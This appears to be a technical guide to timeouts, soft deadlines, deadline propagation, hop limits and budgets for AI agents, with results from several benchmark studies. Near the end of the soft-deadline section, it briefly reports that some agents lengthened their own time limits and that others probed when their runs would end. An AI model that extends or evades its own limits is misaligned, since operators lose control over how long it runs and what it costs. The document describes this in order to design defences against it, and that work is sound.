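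They then used the recordings to calculate what early restarts would have achieved. A monitor scored each run after 20,000 tokens, and the policy replaced the lower-scoring half with new attempts. The stopped run and its replacement shared a budget of 75,000 tokens, so the new attempt had 55,000 left. In all four settings, restarting lowered the share of tasks solved by about 5 to 8 percentage points compared with letting the first run continue. In the largest setting, the share fell from 46.2% to 41.5%. These were completed runs and the limit counted tokens, so the result applies to slow or failing agents, not to agents that hang.

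Part of the loss comes from discarding the stopped run's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), the new attempt can inspect and reuse the stopped run's code edits but does not receive its conversation, because written summaries tended to lock the new attempt into the earlier faulty reasoning. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the system's results with one model, which solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% with restarts from scratch and 71.8% with restarts that kept the edits.

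Restarting an agent does not always help, even when it keeps experience from earlier attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) compared strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents that continued from their current state succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for agents that restarted with experience from earlier attempts. The same kind of restart improved final success on another benchmark, MettleBench. Operators should therefore compare restarting with continuing on their own system's tasks before choosing a short timeout.

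### Two limits in one system

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit of 300 seconds for each call to Tamarin, a program that checks mathematical models of security protocols, with a limit of 3,600 seconds for each task. Its three agents turn a written description of a protocol into a model that Tamarin can check. The Architect writes the protocol's rules, the Auditor writes the security properties, and the Arbiter decides which agent works next.

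Of 1,567 calls to Tamarin, 29 (1.85%) timed out. The timeouts occurred in 14 of the 149 tasks, and all 14 finished. No task reached the 3,600-second limit. The median task took 1,058 seconds, or 29% of the limit, but the longest took 3,374 seconds. An operator who looked only at the median might have cut the limit to 30 minutes, which would have stopped the longest task just over halfway through.

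In 93% of the timeouts, the agent revised its model and resolved the problem in the same turn. If timeouts continued, the Arbiter reviewed the history and judged whether the agent was making progress. It could then grant more attempts or pass the repair to another agent. Xiao and colleagues describe one case in which two checks in a row ran for the full 300 seconds. The Arbiter let the Architect continue, and after the Architect rewrote the model three times, the same two checks succeeded in 254 and 129 seconds. Both would have timed out again under a 120-second limit per call.

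The Arbiter judged correctly in that case, but one selected example cannot show how often it does. The low number of timeouts is also partly due to the choice of tasks, because Xiao and colleagues included only protocols whose reference models Tamarin could verify automatically within ten minutes. They write that one hour may be too short for larger protocols. The design is useful because an agent can continue after a failed call, while the task limit caps the total time. Twelve calls that each ran for the full 300 seconds would use up the hour, however much progress the Arbiter saw.

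### When the late answers are the better ones

The share of answers that a deadline cuts off is a poor measure of the value lost. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave the model Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated measurements of laboratory samples. The model had to accept or reject each sample, and the system rejected the sample if the answer came too late. Apart from a negligible deduction, accepting a good sample scored +1, accepting a bad one −1 and rejecting 0. Because rejection was the default, an answer could add value only by accepting a sample.

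With reasoning switched on, the model controlled how long it reasoned. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of its answers arrived in time, and 96% of those used no reasoning tokens. Across 1,200 decisions, the on-time answers gained an average of 0.05 compared with rejecting every sample, while the late ones would have gained 0.25. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time.

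This makes a common calculation misleading. An operator might multiply the share of answers on time by the average value of an answer, which here gives 0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073. The system actually gained 0.023. If p is the share on time and every answer is valid, the overestimate is

p × (1 − p) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers).

It is zero only if late and on-time answers are worth the same, or if all answers fall on one side of the deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues calculated the estimate within groups of similar decisions, it was still about twice the true gain. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.21 compared with 0.07).

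The decisions were synthetic, and the study does not separate the effect of longer reasoning from the difficulty of the decision. Another test with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not detect a difference in the benefit of reasoning between short and long deadlines. Even so, the same pattern could easily arise with invoices. An invoice that matches its order takes little time to check, while one with a hidden discrepancy takes longer, so a short timeout removes many of the cases the company wanted an agent for.

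The right timeout also depends on what the system does when it expires. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted a sample whenever the answer was late. Lateness then did far more harm, and at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds the simple calculation understated the advantage of reasoning instead of overstating it. An orchestrator that sends an invoice to a clerk after a timeout can use a shorter timeout than one that pays the invoice by default, although paying by default is a poor design however long the timeout is.

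A timeout chosen on an idle system can be too short for a busy one. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, ran on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The processor produced three times as much text but generated each answer at about half the speed. If the orchestrator restarts every late request, it adds to the load that caused the delay.

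When the clock starts matters for the same reason. Barazandeh and colleagues tried starting it when the measurement became available instead of when the program sent the request. Preparation and the deliberate spacing of requests were then enough on their own to make at least 96.5% of answers miss the 2.1-second deadline. If a supplier needs a reply by noon, time in the queue counts toward that deadline, but a timeout meant to detect a hung agent should start when the agent starts running.

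### How scores change with the limit

Benchmark results show how much an agent's apparent ability depends on its time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to produce Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which timeouts ended more than half of the failed attempts. The share was 68% for agents in Claude Code and 18% for those in Gemini CLI. These are both harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, but they were tested with different sets of models.

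Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limits by up to 32 times. At the standard limits, the model GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness, Codex, than in another, Terminus-2. The extra time closed this gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. At the longest limit, few timeouts remained except among small models, and most of the remaining failures were tasks that the agents could not solve with the time available.

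They conclude that any fixed budget is arbitrary and recommend testing how results change with it. They also set a minimum budget of 1.5 times what a known correct solution and its checks require. This is a sensible minimum for operators too. If the checks alone on a correct invoice report take four minutes, a five-minute limit is too tight. It is only a minimum because finding a solution takes longer than running a known one.

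A stopped run can still be useful if the orchestrator keeps its unfinished work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops agents after five hours and scores whatever files they have produced. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, and they averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. In the Codex harness, stopped runs scored almost as well as the rest (35.1 and 36.8), so many of them had probably done most of the work. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for data-analysis tasks, counts a late run as a timeout even if a submission file exists. An orchestrator that follows this stricter rule discards more usable work, so it needs a longer timeout.

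*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how often agents miss a deadline and plotting success against the length of the deadline. Operators can plot the same curve from their own logs, but they must include the runs that the current timeout stopped. In the worked example, finished runs average 4.8 minutes under a 12-minute timeout, although the true average for healthy attempts is 10 minutes. An operator who resets the limit to cover 95% of those finished runs will choose 10.9 minutes, see even shorter runs in the next log, and lower the limit again. Operators can find out what the timeout is cutting off by letting a small, supervised sample run well past it.

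### Why limits become outdated

The tasks that agents can handle are getting longer, so a limit that suits this year's agents may stop next year's in the middle of useful work. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has grown from minutes to many hours. The figures cannot be used directly as timeouts because they measure human working time rather than an agent's running time, but developers who hand over longer tasks should expect longer runs.

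Running times have also changed, and a 20-minute limit that seemed generous for older tasks would be far too short for newer ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that most attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 finish in under 20 minutes. Its own tasks are longer and have a 90-minute limit. On these tasks, 79% of failed runs were still working when time ran out, and another 19% stopped too early on their own.

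A new model can also make an existing time limit too long. If the model finishes an invoice check in one minute instead of ten, a 30-minute timeout leaves a hung run unnoticed for much longer than necessary. Operators should review limits whenever the model, the harness, the type of task or the server load changes, not only after repeated timeouts.

### Fixed limits and limits based on progress

A fixed limit needs only a clock, and it gives the orchestrator a definite time by which it will have an answer or a failure. An agent cannot extend the limit by sounding confident, and the limit still applies when an attacker's document keeps an agent busy with plausible work. However, it cuts off slow, difficult tasks as well as hung ones, and the results with Claude Haiku suggest that this can remove the most valuable answers first.

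A limit based on progress avoids this by stopping silent agents early and giving working agents more time, but reliable signs of progress are hard to find. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether several monitors could tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors did no better than chance. In the largest setting, the probability of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one rose to only 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still active. Even comparing the agent's final edits with the correct solution, which no monitor would have during a run, gave only 62%.

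These results are evidence against stopping an agent because its work looks unpromising, but not against stopping one that has gone silent, which is much easier to detect. They therefore support using an idle timeout for silence and a fixed time limit for each attempt that is long enough for most healthy runs to finish. A progress check can then determine whether to extend an attempt, but no extension can go past a fixed limit on the whole task.

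Progress checks are more reliable when the evidence comes from outside the agent. In MASTA, the Arbiter could see from Tamarin's results whether a check had succeeded. An invoice agent could show progress by matching another invoice line to the purchase order, if ordinary code confirms the match. If 38 of 40 lines match when the time runs out, a five-minute extension is easy to justify, but an agent that has reported "almost done" three times without a new match should not get one.

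## Whether an agent can keep to a deadline by itself

A hard timeout works whatever the agent does, but it can interrupt a report or a payment partway through. A soft deadline gives the agent a chance to finish in an orderly way, for example by reporting the 31 invoice lines it has checked and listing the nine it has not. A soft deadline works only if the agent can tell how much time has passed and wraps up in time.

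A language model has no internal clock, so an agent has to work out the time from cues in its context, such as a clock tool, a timestamp in a log or a test report that gives the test's duration. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how much agents depend on these cues by asking three agents how long a finished run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the cues and 5.38 without them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the cues. Short exam questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. On the other tasks, all three agents were within a factor of two even without the cues.

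### Working for a set time

The main experiment tested whether an agent can work for as long as a user asks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering exam questions, programming, computer use and automated research. Each agent attempted each task three times and was told how long to work each time. Each period was usually four times as long as the one before, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks.

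An agent could run past the requested time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest time requested for that task. The timer ran outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent worked. The agent could check the time but could not see or change the recorded runtime.

| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
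| Within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| More than 5% early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| More than 5% late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factors by which runs missed the requested time, in either direction. For a 20-minute request, a deviation of 2.86 means a run of about 7 or 57 minutes. Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped too early on 89% of the longest ones, because it mostly took as long as the task needed. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on short requests.

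Fable had run in the Claude Code harness and Astra in Codex, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable was on time in 5% of its runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex. Astra was on time in 61% of its runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code. The model mattered more than the harness, although Astra clearly did worse in Claude Code. Part of that drop may come from the outside service that carried the swapped runs. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through the service, seven were on time instead of 12.

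An agent that finishes on time may not have worked for the whole period. Among 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, there were 14 in which the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish and another 74 in which it re-checked earlier work. If an agent finishes an invoice in five minutes and then sleeps for 15, the orchestrator waits those 15 minutes for a result that already exists. The extra time seldom improved the work. On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

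*AgentTime* tests whether an agent works for a set time, which is different from finishing before a deadline. An agent told to work for 20 minutes that finishes in five fails the test but would meet a 20-minute deadline. The late runs aren't equivalent to missed deadlines either, since an agent told to work for a full 20 minutes has a reason to go slightly over. The results do show that current models differ greatly in how closely they follow a time in their instructions, at least for the one wording tested.

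### Finishing before a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two agents, playing a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiate contract terms such as salary, vacation days and start date. The agents had a deadline of 240, 300 or 360 seconds and no clock. Each message used up time as if a person were speaking it at 150 words a minute.

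Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they knew only the total time, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when every message also gave the seconds left. With a limit on messages instead of time, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, even when the limit was five messages.

The negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so a lack of room for a deal does not explain the failures. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents accepted far fewer of them without it. A message limit is probably easier to follow than a time limit because the model can count the messages in its context.

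In follow-up tests, Sehgal and colleagues compared the countdown with an instruction to estimate, before each message, how much time was left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time only | Agent estimates the time left | Every message gives the time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
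| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total time in every message helped the first two models a little and GPT-5-mini not at all. In another test, telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to act urgently because the deadline was approaching worked better than giving it an exact countdown. That model therefore had trouble acting on the time left as well as tracking it. The countdown produced a statistically significant benefit in only five of the study's ten model settings, and all of these models are older than the ones in AgentTime. An operator should test the wording of a time warning on the model that will receive it.

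In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model took on each problem without a limit, then allowed it 75% of that time and counted late answers as wrong. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B finished only 30% to 33% of their answers in time. The models could call a timer, but some hardly used it. Qwen3-14B called it on at most 10% of the problems in each of three tests.

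Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to manage its time. The model first learned from examples in which larger models worked within time limits. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If t is the time the model took and T is the limit, the score was

- 0 if t > T
- f if the answer was on time but wrong
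- f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) if the answer was on time and correct.

Here f is a fixed reward for a properly formatted answer on time, and r is the reward for a correct one. The last term is a bonus for using the available time, weighted by λ. The sine curve flattens near the limit, so an answer at 90% of the limit earns 99% of the bonus and the model gains little by answering later.

Training raised the share of AIME answers given on time from 30.0% to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from the examples, which alone had raised the share to 46.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without time limits reached only 33.3%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case the improvement was about seven answers. Nearly half the answers were still late, and the share both on time and correct rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%.

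*Engagement Process* by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) reports a larger effect, with limits in tokens instead of seconds. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding one for any correct answer and another only for a correct answer within the requested budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the first answered correctly within budget 28.4% of the time and the second 73.3%, although their overall accuracy was similar. This suggests that models overrun partly because their training rewarded correct answers regardless of how long they took.

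Newer models appear to pay more attention to stated limits. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of every limit. Claude Opus 5.5 read its deadline early and paced its work to fit. When the researchers changed only the limit in its instructions, its pace changed too, and no run reached the limit. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same number of hours on one task whether its instructions gave it eight hours or sixteen.

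A stated limit can therefore lengthen a run as well as shorten it. If an operator allows Opus two hours for a one-hour job, Opus may spend much of the second hour on work of little value. This depends on the task, since longer runs in *OWE-Bench* brought further but diminishing gains.

### Warning that the time will not be enough

An agent that cannot finish in time is still useful if it gives an early warning, because the orchestrator can then extend the limit or pass the invoice to a clerk. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could give such warnings when solving puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The budgets were mostly in tokens, not clock time. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then showed the model the record up to each step and asked it either to estimate a range for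 how much more the task would use or to declare the task impossible.

For every model and type of task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models still classified the task as feasible in more than 70% of cases after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little time was left to act on a warning.

Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run when the model first declared it "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models also missed many failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave a warning in only 62 of 169 failed runs. An orchestrator can treat a warning as a reason to review the task, but it cannot assume that a run will finish just because the agent gave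 no warning.

These results look better than those of Srinivasan and colleagues' monitors, but a model in *BAGEN* could be right simply by recognising that a task was hard. The monitors had to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

The forecast an agent makes before it starts is also a poor basis for a time limit. In AgentTime, most forecasts in minutes were too high. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but when no duration was requested, their median runtimes were between 6 and 13 minutes. Agents in *BAGEN* forecast tokens instead, and mostly guessed too low. An operator cannot correct both errors with one rule, so recorded running times are a safer guide.

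### A soft deadline, then a hard timeout

Agents do not reliably keep to deadlines, so they need a hard timeout, but an earlier warning often lets them leave usable work. The warning comes at a soft deadline, when the program running the agent tells it to start nothing new, save its state, and report what it has finished and what remains. At the hard timeout, the program ends the run whether or not the agent has reported.

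The search agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) has 300 seconds for each question. After 210 seconds, the program sends it a message to stop using tools and submit its best answer. The program also blocks further searching and reading, so the agent cannot continue either one even if it ignores the message.

*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a multi-agent research system, enforces its time limit in four stages. If the limit is T, the system begins shutting down at 0.9T and reaches the soft deadline at T. If there is still no answer 200 seconds after T, the program assembles one from the results on the system's shared board, without using the language model. This third stage covers an agent that does not react to the earlier warning at all. The hard timeout comes 300 seconds after T.

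The gap between the soft deadline and the hard timeout depends on how long the agent's steps take, because an agent that reads new messages only between steps won't see the warning until its current step ends. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this delay with an assistant that wrote documents while urgent emails arrived. It missed 53% of the email deadlines when it saw new messages only after finishing a section of its document, and 31% when messages could interrupt it.

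Let s be the longest possible step, n the number of steps needed to save and report, w the longest each of those can take, and m a small margin. Then the gap must be at least

s + n × w + m.

Suppose the invoice agent's model calls are limited to 90 seconds and its tool calls to 60 seconds, so one step can take up to 150 seconds. Saving the checked lines and sending the report take two more steps of up to 100 seconds each. With a 10-second margin, the gap is 150 + 200 + 10 = 360 seconds, or six minutes.

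Basing the gap on typical step times would make it much shorter. In AgentTime, Astra's steps in Claude Code took a median of 25 seconds, so a gap of three steps would be only 75 seconds, and a single slow tool call could use up all the time for saving. A fixed percentage is also risky for short tasks, since a warning at 90% of a five-minute limit leaves only 30 seconds.

The six minutes can either come out of the agent's working time or be added after it. In the earlier timeout example, 95% of healthy attempts finished within 30 minutes. If the hard timeout stays at 30 minutes, the soft deadline has to be at 24, when only 91% have finished. If the soft deadline is at 30 minutes and the hard timeout at 36, the agent keeps its full working time, but each hung attempt lasts six minutes longer.

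Saving work as the agent goes shortens the gap. If ordinary code records each invoice line as soon as the agent checks it, only the report remains after the warning, and the gap falls to 260 seconds. The checked lines also survive if the agent hangs and never reads the warning.

The agent's instructions should give the soft deadline, not the hard timeout. Otherwise, an agent that uses nearly all of its time, as Astra did in *OWE-Bench*, could run slightly over and lose its report. A six-minute gap between the two is enough for a 15% overrun on 30 minutes, which is four and a half minutes, but not for an overrun like Fable's on short requests, where the median run took 1.8 times as long as requested. The hard timeout will often end such an agent's run.

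The timer must be beyond the agent's reach, because agents have lengthened their own time limits. The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, did so in 2024. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite a public investigation of agents that tried to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's own experiment, a separate process keeps the time outside the agent's environment, which is a good model for operators. The invoice agent can read the clock and ask for five more minutes, but only the program that runs the timer can grant them.

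## Passing deadlines and expiry limits from agent to agent

A hard timeout ends the wait for whoever set it, but agents further down the chain may not receive that deadline. Suppose the orchestrator waits up to 30 minutes for an invoice check. The worker agent doing the check has its own settings, which allow up to three attempts of 12 minutes each, with 2 minutes of setup before each one, so it can take 3 × (2 + 12) = 42 minutes. In that case, the second attempt ends at minute 28 and the setup for the third ends at minute 30, so the orchestrator stops waiting just as the third attempt begins.

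In the earlier timeout example, 20% of attempts hung and the healthy ones took 10 minutes on average. Under those assumptions, each attempt has a 56% chance of finishing within 12 minutes, and the orchestrator gets its answer in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, the worker starts a third attempt after the orchestrator has stopped waiting. That attempt runs for eight minutes on average and produces a late answer slightly more than half the time.

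If the worker only reads documents, the company loses some computing time. If the worker can also approve payments, the worker and a clerk may both pay the supplier, because the orchestrator may have sent the invoice to the clerk by minute 30.

### Passing on the time that remains

The remedy is deadline propagation, in which each program passes the remaining time to the next. gRPC, a widely used system that lets one program call a function in another over a network, has this built in. In the example in gRPC's *Deadlines*, a client requests a user's profile from a server at 13:00:00 and allows two seconds. The server spends half a second on its own work, then requests the user's transactions from a billing server and allows it the remaining 1.5 seconds. At 13:00:02 the client and the first server both stop waiting, and the billing server is notified that the call is over.

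With the same arrangement, the invoice worker would receive its 30-minute limit at the start. At minute 28, setup alone would use up the remaining two minutes, so the worker would report a failure instead of starting a third attempt. It could also plan two 13-minute attempts, which with setup would fill the 30 minutes exactly and raise the chance of an answer in time from 80.6% to 82.5%. That gain is small. The main benefit of passing on the deadline is that no attempt continues after the orchestrator has stopped waiting.

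The server in gRPC's example passes on all the time it has left. An agent that must combine the results afterwards should keep some back:

time passed on = time received − time already spent − time needed to finish afterwards.

Suppose every agent in a chain spends two minutes before it delegates and needs four minutes to write up the result. If the first agent has 30 minutes, the next four get 24, 18, 12 and 6 minutes, leaving no time for a sixth agent. A deadline also limits the length of the chain, if the program running each agent refuses tasks it has no time for.

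That program should also do the subtraction, because a language model may get it wrong or skip it. It should compare the time it receives with its own maximum and use the smaller of the two. An agent can then shorten the deadline for the agents below it but never extend it, and the run still has a time limit if the caller sends no deadline or a very long one.

gRPC sets no deadline unless the developer does, so by default a client can wait forever. Propagation also depends on the programming language. It is on by default in Java and Go, but in C++ the developer has to turn it on. If one program in the chain is written in C++ with propagation off, the deadline is lost there and the calls beyond it may have no limit at all.

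Some work should not inherit the caller's deadline. If the worker has approved a payment at minute 29, the accounts still need an entry for it at minute 31, even if the orchestrator has stopped waiting. That bookkeeping step needs its own limit. Passing on the deadline suits work whose only purpose is to answer the caller.

### Clock times and durations

An agent can pass on a deadline as a clock time ("stop at 10:30") or as a duration ("stop in 30 minutes"). If the worker receives a clock time and its own clock runs fast, it stops early by the amount its clock is ahead. With a duration, the worker starts counting only when the message arrives, so it stops late by however long the message took to reach it.

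The table shows when the worker would stop if the orchestrator sent the task at 10:00 with a deadline of 10:30.

| Situation | Worker told "10:30" | Worker told "30 minutes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clocks agree, delivery takes one second | 10:30:00 | 10:30:01 |
| Worker's clock is three minutes fast | 10:27:00 | 10:30:01 |
| Worker's clock is three minutes slow | 10:33:00 | 10:30:01 |
| Clocks agree, task waits 20 minutes in a queue | 10:30:00 | 10:50:00 |

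gRPC uses both forms. As Tattermusch (2020), in *Dealing with client/server time diff (skew)*, explained to a developer, the programs at each end work with clock times, but gRPC converts the deadline to a duration for the journey between them. This works well for direct calls, where delivery usually takes a fraction of a second.

Agents often receive tasks through a queue, where a task may wait for minutes or hours. A plain duration works less well here because it doesn't include the wait. The orchestrator can instead send the deadline as a clock time, if the machines' clocks agree closely enough. Servers that synchronize their clocks over the network usually agree to within a second, which is close enough for limits measured in minutes, but a phone or laptop may be much further off. Alternatively, the broker can subtract the time the task spent in the queue from the duration. It can measure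 that time with its own clock, so the other machines' clocks don't have to agree.

Clock errors can also make finished work look late. According to Temporal's *Troubleshoot the deadline-exceeded error*, if a worker's clock drifts behind the Temporal service's clock by more than the limit on a single attempt, the service reports an error that the activity completed after its timeout. A 40-second lag would cause this error with a 30-second limit, but not with a 12-minute one.

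### Three meanings of time to live

A deadline sets when an agent should stop working for its caller. A time-to-live limit may serve a quite different purpose, depending on whether it applies to time, hops or storage.

| Meaning | What it counts | Fault it should prevent | Effect of setting it too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message expiry | Time since the sender issued the message | An agent carries out a stale order | Valid orders lapse when the queue is busy |
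| Hop limit | Handovers from agent to agent | Agents delegate a task endlessly | A task never reaches the agent that could do it |
| Record retention | Time the system stores a task and its result | Old records pile up | The system deletes a result before anyone reads it |

A broker typically checks a message's expiry time only when it delivers the message, so an agent can still act on the message after it expires. Suppose an order to pay an invoice expires at 11:00. The agent fetches it at 10:58, spends 20 minutes checking the details and pays at 11:18. If an action is hard to undo, the tool that carries it out should check the expiry time again immediately beforehand.

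Retention limits cause trouble in the opposite direction. If an agent finishes at 02:00 and the system deletes results after an hour, an orchestrator that restarts at 08:00 won't find the result. It may then treat the work as never done and assign it again.

A setting called "ttl" with a value of 60 could mean that an order is valid for 60 seconds, that agents may pass it on 60 times or that the system keeps the result for 60 seconds. The danger is greatest when one field controls two of these, because a developer who raises the number to keep results for a week may also make week-old payment orders valid. Separate names, such as "expires_at", "hops_left" and "keep_result_until", prevent this mistake. A reviewer of a system that already uses "ttl" needs to find out what it counts, when the count starts and what happens when it runs out.

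### Why a hop limit does not bound the work

A hop limit caps the length of each chain of agents, but an agent may start several chains at once. In the earlier example, one request produced 780 further tasks within a hop limit of four.

If each agent delegates to b others and the hop limit is h, the total number of agents, including the first, is

1 + b + b² + … + bʰ = (bʰ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

If each agent starts four sub-agents and there are five levels below the first agent, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 agents. Removing the last level reduces the total to 341, while halving the number of sub-agents to two while keeping all five levels reduces it to 63. A cap on how many agents each one may start is therefore at least as important as the hop limit.

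A deadline doesn't solve the problem either, because agents on the same level work at the same time. If each of the 1,365 agents works for five minutes and then delegates, the six levels take exactly 30 minutes. Every agent meets the deadline and no chain exceeds the hop limit, but the company pays for almost 114 hours of agent time.

To cap the total, all the agents working on a request need to share one budget, counted in model calls, tokens or money. The simplest way is to divide it at each handover. Suppose the orchestrator has 100 model calls. It keeps 20 and gives 20 to each of four agents. Each of those agents keeps four and gives four to each of four sub-agents. The sub-agents have too few calls to divide again, so they do the work themselves. As long as the program that makes the calls enforces each share, the 21 agents can make at most 100 calls in total (20 + 16 + 64), however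 they behave.

Dividing the budget can leave one agent with no calls while another has some to spare. A single counter for the whole request avoids this, because every agent draws from the same 100 calls. However, one runaway agent can then use them all, and every call has to wait for the counter. A practical compromise is a shared counter with a cap on how many calls any one agent can use.

Both the hop count and the budget fail if an agent can reset them. An agent that starts a new request, instead of passing on the one it received, may get a fresh hop count and another 100 calls. The program that creates tasks must therefore copy the remaining allowance into every task an agent creates, and attach an identifier for the original request so that an operator can total the calls.

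### A retention limit in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to use tools and data held by other programs. The agent's program, called the client, asks a server to run a tool. Some tools take too long for the client to hold a connection open while it waits. According to *Tasks*, the introductory guide to the MCP extension of the same name, many clients and the machines between client and server impose timeouts that make this impractical beyond a few seconds.

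The MCP Tasks extension lets the server reply immediately with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then periodically checks the task's status until it is completed, failed or cancelled. Each task's ttlMs field gives its time to live in milliseconds. In the draft specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the count starts when the server creates the task, not when the tool finishes. A value of null means no limit. Once the time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed at any point and then delete it.

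ttlMs is mainly a retention limit rather than a deadline for the work, because it allows the server to discard the task but doesn't require it to stop anything. A client may also use it as a fallback limit and give up on a task that shows no update by then. In one example in the specification, the server creates a task at 10:30 with a ttlMs of 60,000 (one minute) and reports successful completion at 10:50, so a client that gave up at 10:31 would have missed a valid result.

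The limit runs from the task's creation, so a long run leaves less time to collect the result. If the invoice worker can take 42 minutes and the orchestrator may be down for an hour, the limit has to be at least 102 minutes. With a one-hour limit, a run that took the full 42 minutes would leave 18 minutes to collect the result. The server can also change ttlMs while the task exists, so the client should read it again at each status check.

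The server chooses the value, and the extension has no field for the client to send its own deadline. A client that wants the work to end by 10:30 has to arrange this separately, for example through an argument the tool accepts. The client can also ask the server to cancel, but the server does not have to comply.

An expired task is hard to diagnose. The server may reply that the task has expired, or only that it cannot find the task. Both replies use the same error code, which also covers an identifier that never existed. The orchestrator should therefore save each task's identifier and expiry time when it receives them. If the task is later missing, the orchestrator can at least tell that the work began and may have finished.

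### What A2A leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard that agents from different developers can use to give each other tasks. An agent that receives a task through A2A may use MCP to reach the tools it needs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes nine task states for version 1.0. A task normally goes from "submitted" to "working". The final states are "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected". In two other states, the task is interrupted while the agent waits for further input or for authorization. The ninth state covers tasks whose state is unknown.

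None of these states means "expired" or "timed out". An agent that runs out of time has to report the task as failed or canceled, and the orchestrator can recognise the cause only if the agent adds it to the status message. The state names also changed in version 1.0. The Agentic AI Foundation lists "completed" among the old names, so a monitoring program that searches for that exact word needs an update.

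The specification defines how a task moves between states but sets almost no limits on how long it can stay in one.

| Limit | What the A2A specification provides |
| --- | --- |
| How long the caller waits | No maximum; by default, until the task ends or needs input or authorization |
| How long the agent may work | No field |
| When a message expires | No field |
| How often agents may pass a task on | No field |
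| How long the agent keeps the task's record | Left to the agent |
| How long an agent waits when it sends a status notification | 10 to 30 seconds recommended |

One passage in the specification requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, but another requires it to wait until the task reaches a final state or is interrupted, unless the caller asks otherwise. A caller should be prepared to wait and should set its own hard timeout.

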